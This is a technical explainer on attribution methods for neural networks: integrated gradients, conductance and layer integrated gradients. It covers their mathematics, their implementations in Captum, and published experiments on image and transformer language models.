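# Layer integrated gradients, conductance and neuron attribution in transformer language models

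## Integrated gradients and the parts of a transformer

Integrated gradients is a method for dividing a neural network's output among its inputs. Each input receives a positive or negative score, and the scores add up to the output minus its value at a reference point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and tried it on image classifiers, text models and a chemistry model. Researchers have since applied it inside networks to score hidden layers, attention heads and single neurons. Doing this in a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, raises difficulties that do not arise at the input, mostly because of how the transformer's parts connect.

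### From token ids to logits

A language model takes text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer replaces each token with an integer, its id in a fixed vocabulary. The model first uses the id to select one row of a large table, the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The model does not use the id again.

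The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every later block adds its output. This picture comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). With $x^l$ for the stream as it enters layer $l$,

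$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{Attn}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l,\text{mid}}).$$

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one. A softmax turns these comparisons into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses the weights to average the value vectors from the same positions, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Information passes between token positions only in attention blocks.

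The MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by one matrix (the up projection) to get a hidden vector that is typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix (the down projection) to return to the width of the stream. An MLP neuron is one coordinate of the hidden vector after the nonlinearity and before the down projection. The MLP output is the vector that the block adds to the stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this output as a sum over neurons, $\sum_u n_u w_u$, where $n_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$ and $w_u$ is its fixed row of the down projection. A neuron's activation therefore determines only how much of its row is added to the stream.

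Older transformers add a position vector to each token embedding, while current ones mostly apply position information to the queries and keys inside attention, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. Many current MLP blocks, unlike early ones, multiply two projections of the stream coordinate by coordinate, with one projection acting as a gate. In these blocks, a neuron is one coordinate of the product.

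After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix. This yields one number per vocabulary token, the logit, and a softmax over the logits gives the probabilities for the next token. Since the final stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for every head, every MLP block and the original embedding. (This is exact only if one ignores normalisation, as most treatments do, because normalisation rescales the stream by a factor that depends on the whole vector.) Each term covers only what a component adds directly to the logit. If a head in layer 3 changes what the MLP block in layer 10 computes, the head's term does not include the effect of that change. Gradients include such indirect effects as well as the direct ones.

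### The formula and what it guarantees

An attribution is a score for how much one part of a model, such as an input, a neuron or a position in a layer, contributed to one output. It needs a target, which is the single number being explained. The target can be a logit, but adding the same constant to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so the difference between two logits has a clearer meaning. Probability is a riskier target, since it is exponential in the logits, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that it exaggerates effects near a threshold and hides them elsewhere.

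The gradient of the target gives the target's rate of change with respect to each coordinate of a given vector. One backward pass computes it for all inputs and internal activations. Multiplying each rate by the coordinate's value gives a quick attribution, which would be correct if the model were linear.

A gradient score fails where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient score gives $x$ no credit, even though only $x$ could have raised the output. This is called saturation. The attention softmax in a transformer can saturate too. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change to the query barely changes the weights,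 while a very different query might shift them to other tokens. *AtP* (2024), a paper on fast gradient estimates of internal effects, found many components whose importance the gradient badly understated, notably queries and keys.

Integrated gradients gets round the flat region by starting somewhere else. One picks a baseline $x'$, the reference input from which to measure the change in the target $F$, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$, and averages the gradient along the way:

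$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the path is $x = 2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

That the score equals the whole change is no accident. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))$. The chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus then give

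$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big),$$

$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = \sum_i \text{IG}_i(x).$$

This property, called completeness, means that the scores add up to the target at the input minus the target at the baseline. The two lines hold for any vector $x$, not just the model's input, as long as the target depends on $x$ and on nothing else that changes along the path. The method can therefore be applied to vectors inside a network.

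In practice, a sum over a finite number of steps replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to approximate the integral to within 5 per cent, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was so nonlinear. If the scores do not add up to the difference in the target, as completeness requires, more steps are needed.

Completeness does not guarantee that the attribution is divided sensibly among the inputs. Take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients attributes the entire change of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight path. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which switches inputs one at a time and averages over the orders, gives each input one half. Both answers are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them "somewhat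 subjective". They prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that proofs of this kind fix the class of methods in advance, so they show that a method is canonical within that class, not that it is free of assumptions.

Some people doubt that completeness is worth having. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, defends using integrated gradients between hidden layers in its post *Interpretability*. In the comments, one reader argued that no sensible method satisfies completeness, and the reply was that scores with no fixed total hardly count as attributions. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that supports the sceptics. It shows that any method that is both complete and linear can fail to beat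 random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to local changes in its input. Completeness is therefore best treated as a constraint on what the scores add up to, and experiments are needed to test whether a high score predicts what happens when somebody changes the thing scored.

### Why attribution for text starts at the embeddings

The straight line from the baseline to the input needs meaningful points in between, which token ids don't provide. Id 1,500 is halfway between ids 1,000 and 2,000 but belongs to an unrelated token, and there is no row to look up between 1,000 and 1,001. The lookup also has no useful gradient, as Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, so the calculation has to start at the embedding vectors. Each token then gets one score per embedding dimension, and these are added to give the token's score.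 Adding them preserves completeness, while taking the length of the vector of scores, a common practice with raw gradients, loses both the total and the sign.

The rest of the network can process intermediate embeddings, although they don't correspond to words. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) argued that gradients at such points may not reflect how the model handles real text, and proposed replacing the straight path with one that stays close to actual word embeddings. The baseline has a similar problem. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding, which matches no token, arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. Others use the embedding of a padding token, the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length.

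Captum, Meta's open-source library for PyTorch models, has a class named LayerIntegratedGradients. According to Captum's source code, the class runs the model on the input and on the baseline, records a chosen layer's activations both times, interpolates between the two records and overwrites the layer with each intermediate value while it collects gradients. The name is confusing because, if the chosen layer is the embedding layer, the recorded activations are the token embeddings and the result is ordinary integrated gradients for the input. Captum's tutorial on film reviews uses the class this way because token indices can't be scaled or subtracted. Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution* applies it to the embedding layer of a Llama 2 chat model, with a prompt about a lawyer named Dave who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, and reports that the most important token for the continuation is "lives".

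That finding is about the prompt and doesn't locate anything inside the model. Most uses of "layer integrated gradients" on text are likewise input attribution. The code also passes the baseline through the embedding lookup like any other input, and the default baseline is the number zero. For a model that takes token ids, the default is therefore the embedding of the token with id 0, which is not necessarily the all-zero vector.

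### Tokens, units and depth

An explanation of a prediction can address which input tokens mattered, which internal units carried their effect, or at what depth in the network the effect took shape. Answering one of these questions reveals little about the others. Miglani and colleagues scored the phrases of the Dave prompt with a sampling method and found that "Palm Coast" pushed the model towards golfing (1.08) and away from hiking (−0.88). These scores would be the same whether one attention head or fifty carried the city's influence to the end of the prompt, and whether that influence arrived in the third layer or the thirtieth.

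Names in the literature blur the distinction here too. In Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, "layer attribution" scores the neurons of a layer for their contribution to the model's output, but "neuron attribution" makes one neuron's activation the target and scores the inputs that produced it. Most research on important neurons runs the other way, from the neuron to the output. An early instance is conductance, the part of integrated gradients that flows through a given hidden neuron, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) defined in *How Important Is a Neuron?*

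The direct way to test whether an internal unit carried an effect is to change it and rerun the rest of the model. Ablation replaces the unit's activation with zero or with its mean over many inputs. Patching replaces it with the value the same unit takes on another input. The resulting change in the target is the measured effect. Zhang and colleagues illustrate patching with an experiment by Meng and colleagues on the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which made the probability of "Seattle" collapse. They then restored the original activations, one layer and one position at a time, and recorded how much of the probability came back. Restoration had the largest effect in early MLP blocks at the tokens of the name and in late attention blocks at the last token.

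Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the unit was necessary, and putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it was sufficient. If either of two heads can produce the right answer alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing, while restoring either one recovers the answer. Ferrando and colleagues also caution that replacing activations with zeros or noise can push a model into states it never reaches on real text. Later components sometimes compensate for a damaged one, so a unit that normally contributes to the output can seem unimportant under ablation.

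Patching needs one forward pass for every unit tested. A 50-layer model with a residual stream 10,000 wide and four neurons per stream dimension has two million MLP neurons at each token position. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect of each patch by multiplying the gradient at the unit by the change that the patch would make there, which scores every unit after a single backward pass. Like other estimates based on a single gradient, it can be inaccurate when the function is flat or curved. In tests on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of this method's error.

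Integrated gradients requires one backward pass per step, which puts its compute between that of the other two methods. If the path moves a single neuron's activation from its replacement value to its actual value and holds every other independent quantity fixed, then by completeness the neuron's score must equal the whole change in the target. Ablation or patching would measure the same effect in one extra forward pass. Integrated gradients therefore saves compute only when many units move together along one path. Each score is then a share of their joint effect, and that share can differ from the effect of changing the unit alone.

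## Conductance: dividing integrated gradients among hidden neurons

As integrated gradients moves a model's input from the baseline to its actual value, the activations of the hidden neurons change too, and the input can affect the target only through them. Conductance divides the attribution according to which neurons it passes through. Dhamdhere and colleagues posted the idea in May 2018 and published a revised paper at ICLR in 2019. They worked with convolutional networks for images and short texts. These networks had no residual connections, so the mathematics is simpler than in a transformer.

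### From the chain rule to a score per neuron

Take a hidden layer with activations $y_1, \dots, y_m$, and suppose that the input affects the target $F$ only through this layer. By the chain rule, the gradient at input $i$ is a sum over the layer's neurons:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}.$$

Putting this sum into the formula for integrated gradients breaks the score of input $i$ into one piece per neuron. The piece that belongs to neuron $j$ is its conductance for that input:

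$$\text{Cond}^{\,j}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Both derivatives are evaluated at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ on the path. Summing over all inputs $i$ gives the neuron's total conductance, $\text{Cond}^{\,j} = \sum_i \text{Cond}^{\,j}_i$.

In a simple linear example, the neurons are $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, the target is $2y_1 + 3y_2$, the baseline is zero and the input is $(1, 2)$. All the derivatives are constant, so each input's contribution through a neuron is the input's value times the neuron's derivative with respect to that input, times the target's derivative with respect to that neuron.

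| | Through $y_1$ | Through $y_2$ | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| $x_2 = 2$ | 4 | −6 | −2 |
| Total conductance | 6 | −3 | 3 |

Each row adds up to an input's score, each column to a neuron's total conductance, and all the entries to the change in the target. The total of −3 for $y_2$ hides a positive contribution from $x_1$ and a larger negative one from $x_2$. Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore use the total to measure a neuron's importance, and the per-input conductances to work out what it responds to.

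The column totals add up correctly in nonlinear networks as well. Summing over the neurons and moving the sum inside the integral gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{Cond}^{\,j} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,d\alpha = \sum_i \text{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

The second equality also follows from the chain rule. It holds only if the layer is a cut, meaning that every path from the input to the target passes through it. Every full layer of a plain layered network is a cut, but a residual connection can carry part of the effect around a block. Since the scores in each layer of a plain network have the same total, adding scores from two layers counts the same change twice.

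Other properties follow from the formula. A neuron has zero conductance if the target never responds to it, or if it never responds to the input. If the network is linear from the hidden layer onwards, a neuron's conductance is its coefficient times the change in its activation. Adding conductances within a layer gives a score for a group of neurons. Dhamdhere and colleagues do this for filters, the learned pattern detectors that a convolutional network applies at every position of an image or sentence.

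### Saturation, signs and internal influence

Before conductance, researchers commonly ranked hidden neurons by activation, or by activation times gradient. The activation of a ReLU neuron is never negative, so it cannot show whether the neuron raised or lowered the target. Multiplying by the gradient gives a sign but brings back the saturation problem.

Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes $y = 2x$ and then $z = \max(y, 1)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. They describe $z$ as saturated at 1, which is true of $\min(y, 1)$ and not of the function they print. With the minimum, this is the earlier saturation example again, except that a hidden neuron, $y$, now moves from 0 to 2 in place of the input. Gradient times activation is zero at the actual input, while conductance gives $y$ a score of 1, the whole change. (With the maximum, $z$ would rise from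 1 to 2. Conductance would again be 1, but gradient times activation would be 2.)

Gradient times activation can also be far too large. If $z = \max(y - 1, 0)$ and $y$ has just passed the threshold at 1.01, the target has risen by only 0.01, but the gradient is 1, so the score is 1.01. Conductance gives 0.01. The paper's own example fails because it puts the input just below the threshold, where the gradient is zero, but the point holds for inputs just above it.

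The closest rival to conductance came from Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, who average the gradient at a neuron over a chosen distribution of inputs. If the distribution is the straight line from the baseline to the input, the score is

$$\text{IntInf}^{\,j}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,d\alpha.$$

Dhamdhere and colleagues call this internal influence. It leaves out how much the neuron's activation changed, and in which direction. Suppose a network computes $y = -x$ and then the target $z = y$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $z$ falls from 0 to −1. The gradient of $z$ with respect to $y$ is 1 throughout, so the internal influence of $y$ is +1, even though $z$ fell and $y$ is the only neuron in its layer. The conductance of $y$ is −1, which equals the change in $z$.

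In a revised version of their paper, Leino and colleagues replied that this objection assumes completeness, a requirement they found "difficult to get behind". They distinguish attribution, the amount of the target assignable to a neuron, from influence, the target's sensitivity to the neuron. One of their axioms requires each input to a linear model to receive its coefficient as its score. By that standard, +1 is correct, because raising $y$ by one unit raises $z$ by one. They prove that the average gradient is the only measure that satisfies their axioms.

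Both scores measure something meaningful, but internal influence is a poor way to rank neurons against each other. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change what the network computes. The neuron's internal influence falls to a tenth of what it was, but its conductance stays the same because its activation changes ten times as much, which cancels the smaller gradient.

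### A path through the hidden layer

Computing conductance from the definition is slow because it needs the derivative of every neuron with respect to every input. A backward pass gives the derivatives of only one number, so a layer of 10,000 neurons would take about 10,000 backward passes at each step. Dhamdhere and colleagues reported that their TensorFlow version scaled badly, and they limited one of their experiments to 100 images for that reason.

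Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a way round this. On the straight path, input $i$ moves at the constant rate $dx_i/d\alpha = x_i - x'_i$. Replacing the difference with this rate and moving the sum over inputs inside the integral gives

$$\text{Cond}^{\,j}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\left(\sum_i \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\right)d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{dy_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

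By the chain rule, the bracket is the rate at which the neuron's activation changes as the input goes from baseline to actual value. Total conductance is therefore a path integral over the hidden layer, along the path that the layer's activations follow. This path is usually curved, whereas layer integrated gradients uses a straight line between the same endpoints, so the two methods can divide the same total differently among the neurons.

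With $n$ steps, and $x^{(k)}$ for the input after step $k$, the integral becomes a sum:

$$\text{Cond}^{\,j}(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big[y_j\big(x^{(k)}\big) - y_j\big(x^{(k-1)}\big)\Big].$$

At each step, one forward pass gives the activations of the whole layer, and one backward pass gives the gradient with respect to all of them. Subtracting the activations at consecutive steps gives the change in each neuron. This takes about as much computation as ordinary integrated gradients, however many neurons the layer has. The ICLR version of the conductance paper presents this as a different way of extending integrated gradients to neurons, with the drawback that it doesn't break down a neuron's score by input. On this path, however, the neuron's total score is its conductance.

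The saturation example shows the size of the error with few steps. With $z = \min(y, 1)$ and five equal steps, $y$ moves by 0.4 each time. The gradients at the ends of the steps are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the sum is $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. The gradients at the starts are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which gives $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$. The true value is 1, and both sums approach it as the steps get smaller.

In Captum's source code, LayerConductance computes the same sum as Shrikumar and colleagues, except that it uses the gradient at the start of each step instead of the end. It runs the model at $n+1$ points, multiplies each difference between successive layer activations by the gradient, and adds up the products. The default integration method is Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which gets its accuracy from pairing specific points with matching weights. LayerConductance uses the points but discards the weights,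 so it is only as accurate as a simple sum. The points also stop short of both ends of the path, by about 0.05 per cent at the default of 50 steps. The class can return a convergence delta, which is the difference between the layer's total score and the actual change in the target. If the layer is a cut, the delta can be used to check whether the approximation is good enough.

Captum computes the per-input form in a separate class, NeuronConductance, which follows the original definition. For one chosen neuron, it multiplies the target's gradient with respect to the neuron by the neuron's gradient with respect to each input, weights the product by the step size, sums over the path and multiplies by the input minus the baseline. The exact integrals add up to the neuron's layer conductance. The computed scores do so only approximately, because the neuron and layer classes place their points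 along the path differently, although Captum's documentation says the scores always add up. Shrikumar and colleagues call their fast version of conductance "Neuron Integrated Gradients", but Captum uses that name for a different method, which explains the neuron's activation and ignores the model's output.

### What the axioms settle

In the ICLR version of the paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues ask whether conductance is the only reasonable score for a neuron. They require scores to be complete, to be linear in the function above the layer, and to be zero for any neuron the target never depends on. For bounded discrete domains, they prove that any method with these properties is a path integral over the hidden layer or a weighted average of several such integrals, but the properties don't determine which path to use.

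The paper narrows the choice by adding a consistency requirement. If the network divides into separate parts, so that each group of neurons depends only on its own group of inputs, then each group of neurons should receive the same total attribution as its inputs. The paper proves that when the inputs are scored with integrated gradients, no single path fixed without regard to the layers below can always meet this requirement.

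Their example is the product $x_1 x_2$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$. Integrated gradients gives each input one half. Now let the hidden layer hold $y_1 = x_1^2$ and $y_2 = x_2$, so that the target is $\sqrt{y_1}\,y_2$. A straight line through the hidden layer gives $y_1$

$$\int_0^1 \frac{t}{2\sqrt{t}}\,dt = \frac{1}{3},$$

although $y_1$ carries the effect of $x_1$ and of nothing else. (The paper prints 2/3, which is the score of $y_2$.) Conductance follows the curve $(t^2, t)$ and gives

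$$\int_0^1 \frac{t}{2t}\cdot 2t\,dt = \frac{1}{2}.$$

This is a good reason to prefer conductance when neuron scores must match input scores. It does not prove that conductance is unique, and the paper acknowledges that such a proof would need another axiom.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) found a gap in the theory behind integrated gradients. The uniqueness claim came from a theorem about sharing costs between customers, which assumes that more demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. Neither assumption holds for neural networks, and without them the claim is false. For example, for the product $x_1 x_2$ with input $(1, 0)$, a path that goes from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, then to $(1,1)$ and back down to $(1,0)$ gives the scores 1 and −1. This path method satisfies all the stated axioms, but no average of monotone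 paths, on which each input moves in one direction only, could produce a negative score here.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no input get a negative score if the target never falls as any input moves from its baseline towards its actual value. Together with completeness, linearity and zero scores for irrelevant inputs, this axiom restricts the choice to averages of monotone paths, at least for smooth functions and, under further conditions, for many networks with ReLUs. They also cite work by Lerma and Lucas, who showed that the straight line, though the simplest, is not the only single path that satisfies the original axioms, including symmetry.

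The repair does not extend to conductance. A hidden neuron can rise and then fall while the input moves steadily in one direction, so the path through the hidden layer need not be monotone. Lundstrom and colleagues take this as a sign that non-monotone paths are useful. It can also produce odd scores. Take one input $x$ that goes from 0 to 1, neurons $y_1 = x$ and $y_2 = 4x(1-x)$, and the target $y_1 y_2$. The target is 0 at both ends, and so is $y_2$. The conductances are nevertheless

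$$\text{Cond}^{\,1} = \int_0^1 4t(1-t)\,dt = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{Cond}^{\,2} = \int_0^1 t\,(4 - 8t)\,dt = -\frac{2}{3}.$$

Patching $y_2$ to its baseline value would change nothing, because $y_2$ already has that value. Its score of −2/3 comes entirely from intermediate inputs. Completeness holds, since the scores add up to zero, but resetting a neuron with a large conductance may have no effect.

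### Experiments on image and text networks

In the first version of the conductance paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues compared scores with the effects of ablation. They used 100 ImageNet pictures and an Inception network, an image classifier with 5,484 filters in the layers they studied. For each picture, they found the ten filters with the highest conductance, switched each off separately and recorded the drop in the logit of the predicted label. They did the same for the other methods. They ran a similar test on a sentiment classifier with 256 filters, using 100 inputs from a collection of film reviews.

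Another experiment tested whether high-scoring filters help tell classes apart. For each of four sets of five ImageNet labels, a linear classifier was trained on only the filters with the highest scores over about 30 training images per label. The ICLR version adds a similar experiment on text, in which the classifier sorts questions into five types by the kind of answer they need, such as a date or a number.

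| | Activation | Internal influence | Gradient × activation | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ablation, images | 0.07 | 0.487 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Correlation with ablation, sentiment | 0.19 | −0.43 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy with 5 filters, images (%) | 46.5 | 48.5 | 56.9 | 68.9 |
| Accuracy with 20 filters, images (%) | 60.5 | 72.5 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Accuracy with 5 filters, questions (%) | 54.2 | 80.6 | 73.2 | 86.6 |
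| Accuracy with 20 filters, questions (%) | 92.1 | 91.5 | 91.4 | 93.6 |

The ablation study, in which gradient times activation did better than conductance, appears only in the 2018 version. The ICLR paper omits it and reports the same image accuracies, so the published case for conductance is based on filter selection, where conductance did best.

The paper discounts the 0.92 as an artefact, arguing that switching off one filter at a time is much like computing a discrete gradient, so the test favours a gradient method. This has some merit, because for a small change, the effect of setting a neuron to zero is almost exactly its gradient times its activation. But switching off a filter is not a small change, and saturation could have lowered the correlation. The high correlation shows that these networks were close to linear over the relevant range. A score that approximates the effect of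 removing a filter is also useful to anyone who wants to know that effect. If single ablations are the wrong standard because conductance measures shares of a joint change, then the 0.79 is weak evidence for conductance too, and so is its lead over internal influence.

Part of the gap may come from the baselines. Ablation and gradient times activation both measure from a filter output of zero, while conductance measures from the filter's output on a black image. Shrikumar and colleagues removed this mismatch in a test on handwritten digits. They took the tenth of a layer's neurons whose activations differed most from their values on the baseline image, reset them all at once to those values, and compared the change in the target with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the first convolutional layer, the average error was 457.9 for conductance with ten steps and 457.3 for the gradient times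 the neuron's change, which takes a single backward pass. In the next layer, the errors were 255.5 and 255.3. Integration did not reduce the error here, but they warn against generalising, because saturation can make a single gradient misleading. DeepLIFT, an older method that passes differences from the baseline back through the network by fixed rules, did better than both, with errors of 422.2 and 145.7. However, it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

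Dhamdhere and colleagues also counted how many filters they had to remove, in order of conductance, before the image classifier changed its prediction. The average was 3.7 and the maximum was 16, with only three pictures needing more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five pictures out of 100. These removal tests are better evidence than the correlations because they test filters together, but the paper gives no count for gradient times activation, the strongest competitor.

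Internal influence did worst on the sentiment model, where its correlation with ablation was negative. The paper attributes this to the method's omission of the embedding values, which were mostly negative. The path form of conductance suggests a slightly different explanation: negative embedding values reverse a score only if they also lower the filter's activation, and they may not, because negative weights can cancel their sign.

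The accuracy figures are a less direct test of importance. They show that a filter carries information about the class, but the network's output may not depend on that filter. The image tests were also small, with about 20 test pictures per label, so one picture changes accuracy by about a percentage point. Internal influence beat conductance by about one point when 15 filters were used to distinguish five kinds of boat and ship. Conductance's lead is largest with five filters and shrinks as more are added.

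Over about 4,000 sentences, almost every filter in the sentiment model contributed to either positive or negative sentiment, but not both. Three filters had high conductance for the words "not good" in the sentence "this is not good", and a different set did for "not bad". In other sentences, the "not bad" filters picked out phrases such as "never boring" and "never fails", while the "not good" filters picked out negations, weaker qualifications and some plain errors. The paper concludes that the network has filters dedicated to negation. The examples make this plausible, but the paper does not test whether removing these filters would make the model misread negated sentences.

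Lundstrom and colleagues later removed filters on a larger scale, ranking the units of ResNet-152, another image classifier, by average conductance. In an early convolutional layer, removing the highest-ranked units first quickly destroyed accuracy, while removing the lowest-ranked first did less damage than removing units at random. In the second-to-last layer the order hardly mattered, which they attribute to importance being spread evenly there. They compared conductance only with random removal, so the result does not show that conductance is better than a simpler score.

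They also applied the per-input form to a picture of two traffic lights, scoring each unit by the conductance that reached it from the region around the right-hand light. To avoid a backward pass per unit, they changed only that region's pixels by a small amount at each step and measured how the units responded. After they removed the top 1 per cent of units by this score, integrated gradients attributed the prediction to the left-hand light, and the model's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996. Removing the top 1 per cent by total conductance instead spread the attribution across the image and lowered the confidence to 0.939. In this single example, the per-input scores predicted which object the model would stop relying on.

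In tests by Ghorbani and Zou (2020), conductance was worse at identifying important filters than their own method, *Neuron Shapley*, which scores a filter by its average contribution to the network's performance across many random subsets of the other filters. Removing the 30 filters ranked highest by Neuron Shapley, out of 17,216, reduced Inception-v3, a later version of the same family of classifiers, to chance accuracy on ImageNet. With conductance's ranking, it took about twice as many. For the class "carousel", accuracy after removing the top ten filters was 64 per cent with conductance and 20 per cent with Neuron Shapley. Ghorbani and Zou report that the two methods need a similar amount of compute.

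Their method has an advantage in this comparison because it scores filters by removing them, which is also how the test works. It also measures performance over many images, while conductance explains one output at a time and has to be averaged afterwards. Still, 60 filters is a tiny fraction of 17,216, and removing 20 filters at random left accuracy unchanged. Conductance does find filters that the network depends on, but less efficiently than a method that accounts for how filters substitute for one another.

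## Layer integrated gradients and its variants

Layer integrated gradients (LIG) treats a hidden layer as if it were the model's input. It moves the layer's activations in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual values, regardless of how the earlier layers would have produced the values in between. Conductance instead moves the model's real input, and the hidden activations change as a result. Two more methods, IG-inputs and IG-activations, come from research on circuits, the sets of components that carry out a particular task in a language model. Papers often call any of these methods "integrated gradients", but they can give the same neuron different scores.

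### How the method works

The calculation has five steps.

1. Run the model on the baseline and record $y'$, the activations of the chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the actual input and record $y$.
3. Run the model on the actual input again, once for each value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and overwrite the layer with $y' + \alpha(y - y')$ each time.
4. Compute the gradient of the target with respect to the overwritten activations, and average it over these runs.
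5. Multiply each neuron's average gradient by the change in its activation, $y_j - y'_j$.

With $G(y)$ for the target as a function of the layer's activations, the result is

$$\text{LIG}_j = (y_j - y'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial y_j}\big(y' + \alpha(y - y')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

This is the integrated gradients formula with $y$ in place of $x$. The proof of completeness carries over, so the scores add up to $G(y) - G(y')$. Here $G(y)$ is the target on the actual input, and $G(y')$ is the target when the layer is set to its baseline activations but the model still runs on the actual input. If the layer is a cut, $G(y')$ equals the target on the baseline input, so the total is $F(x) - F(x')$. If a signal bypasses the layer, as it can through a residual connection, that signal keeps its actual value at every step, and the total may be quite different.

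Captum's code follows the same procedure. In the forum thread *LayerIntegratedGradients throwing error when using BART*, a user traced it on BART, an encoder-decoder model. The code ran the model once on the text, once on a baseline of the same length, and then on a batch of 50 copies of the text, where the user's program failed. There is one copy for each of the 50 default integration steps. Each copy passes through the layers below the chosen one as usual, but the code discards the result when it overwrites the chosen layer.

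Captum can score several layers in one call if none of them feeds into another. If a later layer depended entirely on an earlier one, overwriting the later layer would erase the effect of any change to the earlier one, so the earlier layer's gradient would be zero.

### Straight lines and curves

A small example shows how the methods differ. Let the input $x$ go from 0 to 1, and let a hidden layer compute $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x^2$. The target is the product $h_1 h_2$, which rises from 0 to 1. Its gradient is $h_2$ with respect to $h_1$ and $h_1$ with respect to $h_2$.

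For conductance, the layer follows the curve $(t, t^2)$, so

$$\text{Cond}^{\,1} = \int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad \text{Cond}^{\,2} = \int_0^1 t \cdot 2t\,dt = \frac{2}{3}.$$

For LIG, both activations rise together along the line $(\alpha, \alpha)$, so

$$\text{LIG}_1 = \text{LIG}_2 = \int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Both pairs add up to 1. Conductance attributes more to $h_2$ because $h_2$ rises mostly late, when $h_1$ is already large and each increase in $h_2$ adds more to the product.

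Halfway along their paths, conductance evaluates the gradient at $(0.5, 0.25)$ and LIG at $(0.5, 0.5)$. No input produces the second pair, since $h_2$ is always the square of $h_1$. In a transformer, LIG can likewise run the later layers on combinations of activations that the earlier layers would never produce, and gradients there may reveal little about the model's normal behaviour. Conductance only partly avoids this problem, because it gets its activations by running the earlier layers on blended embeddings that match no real text.

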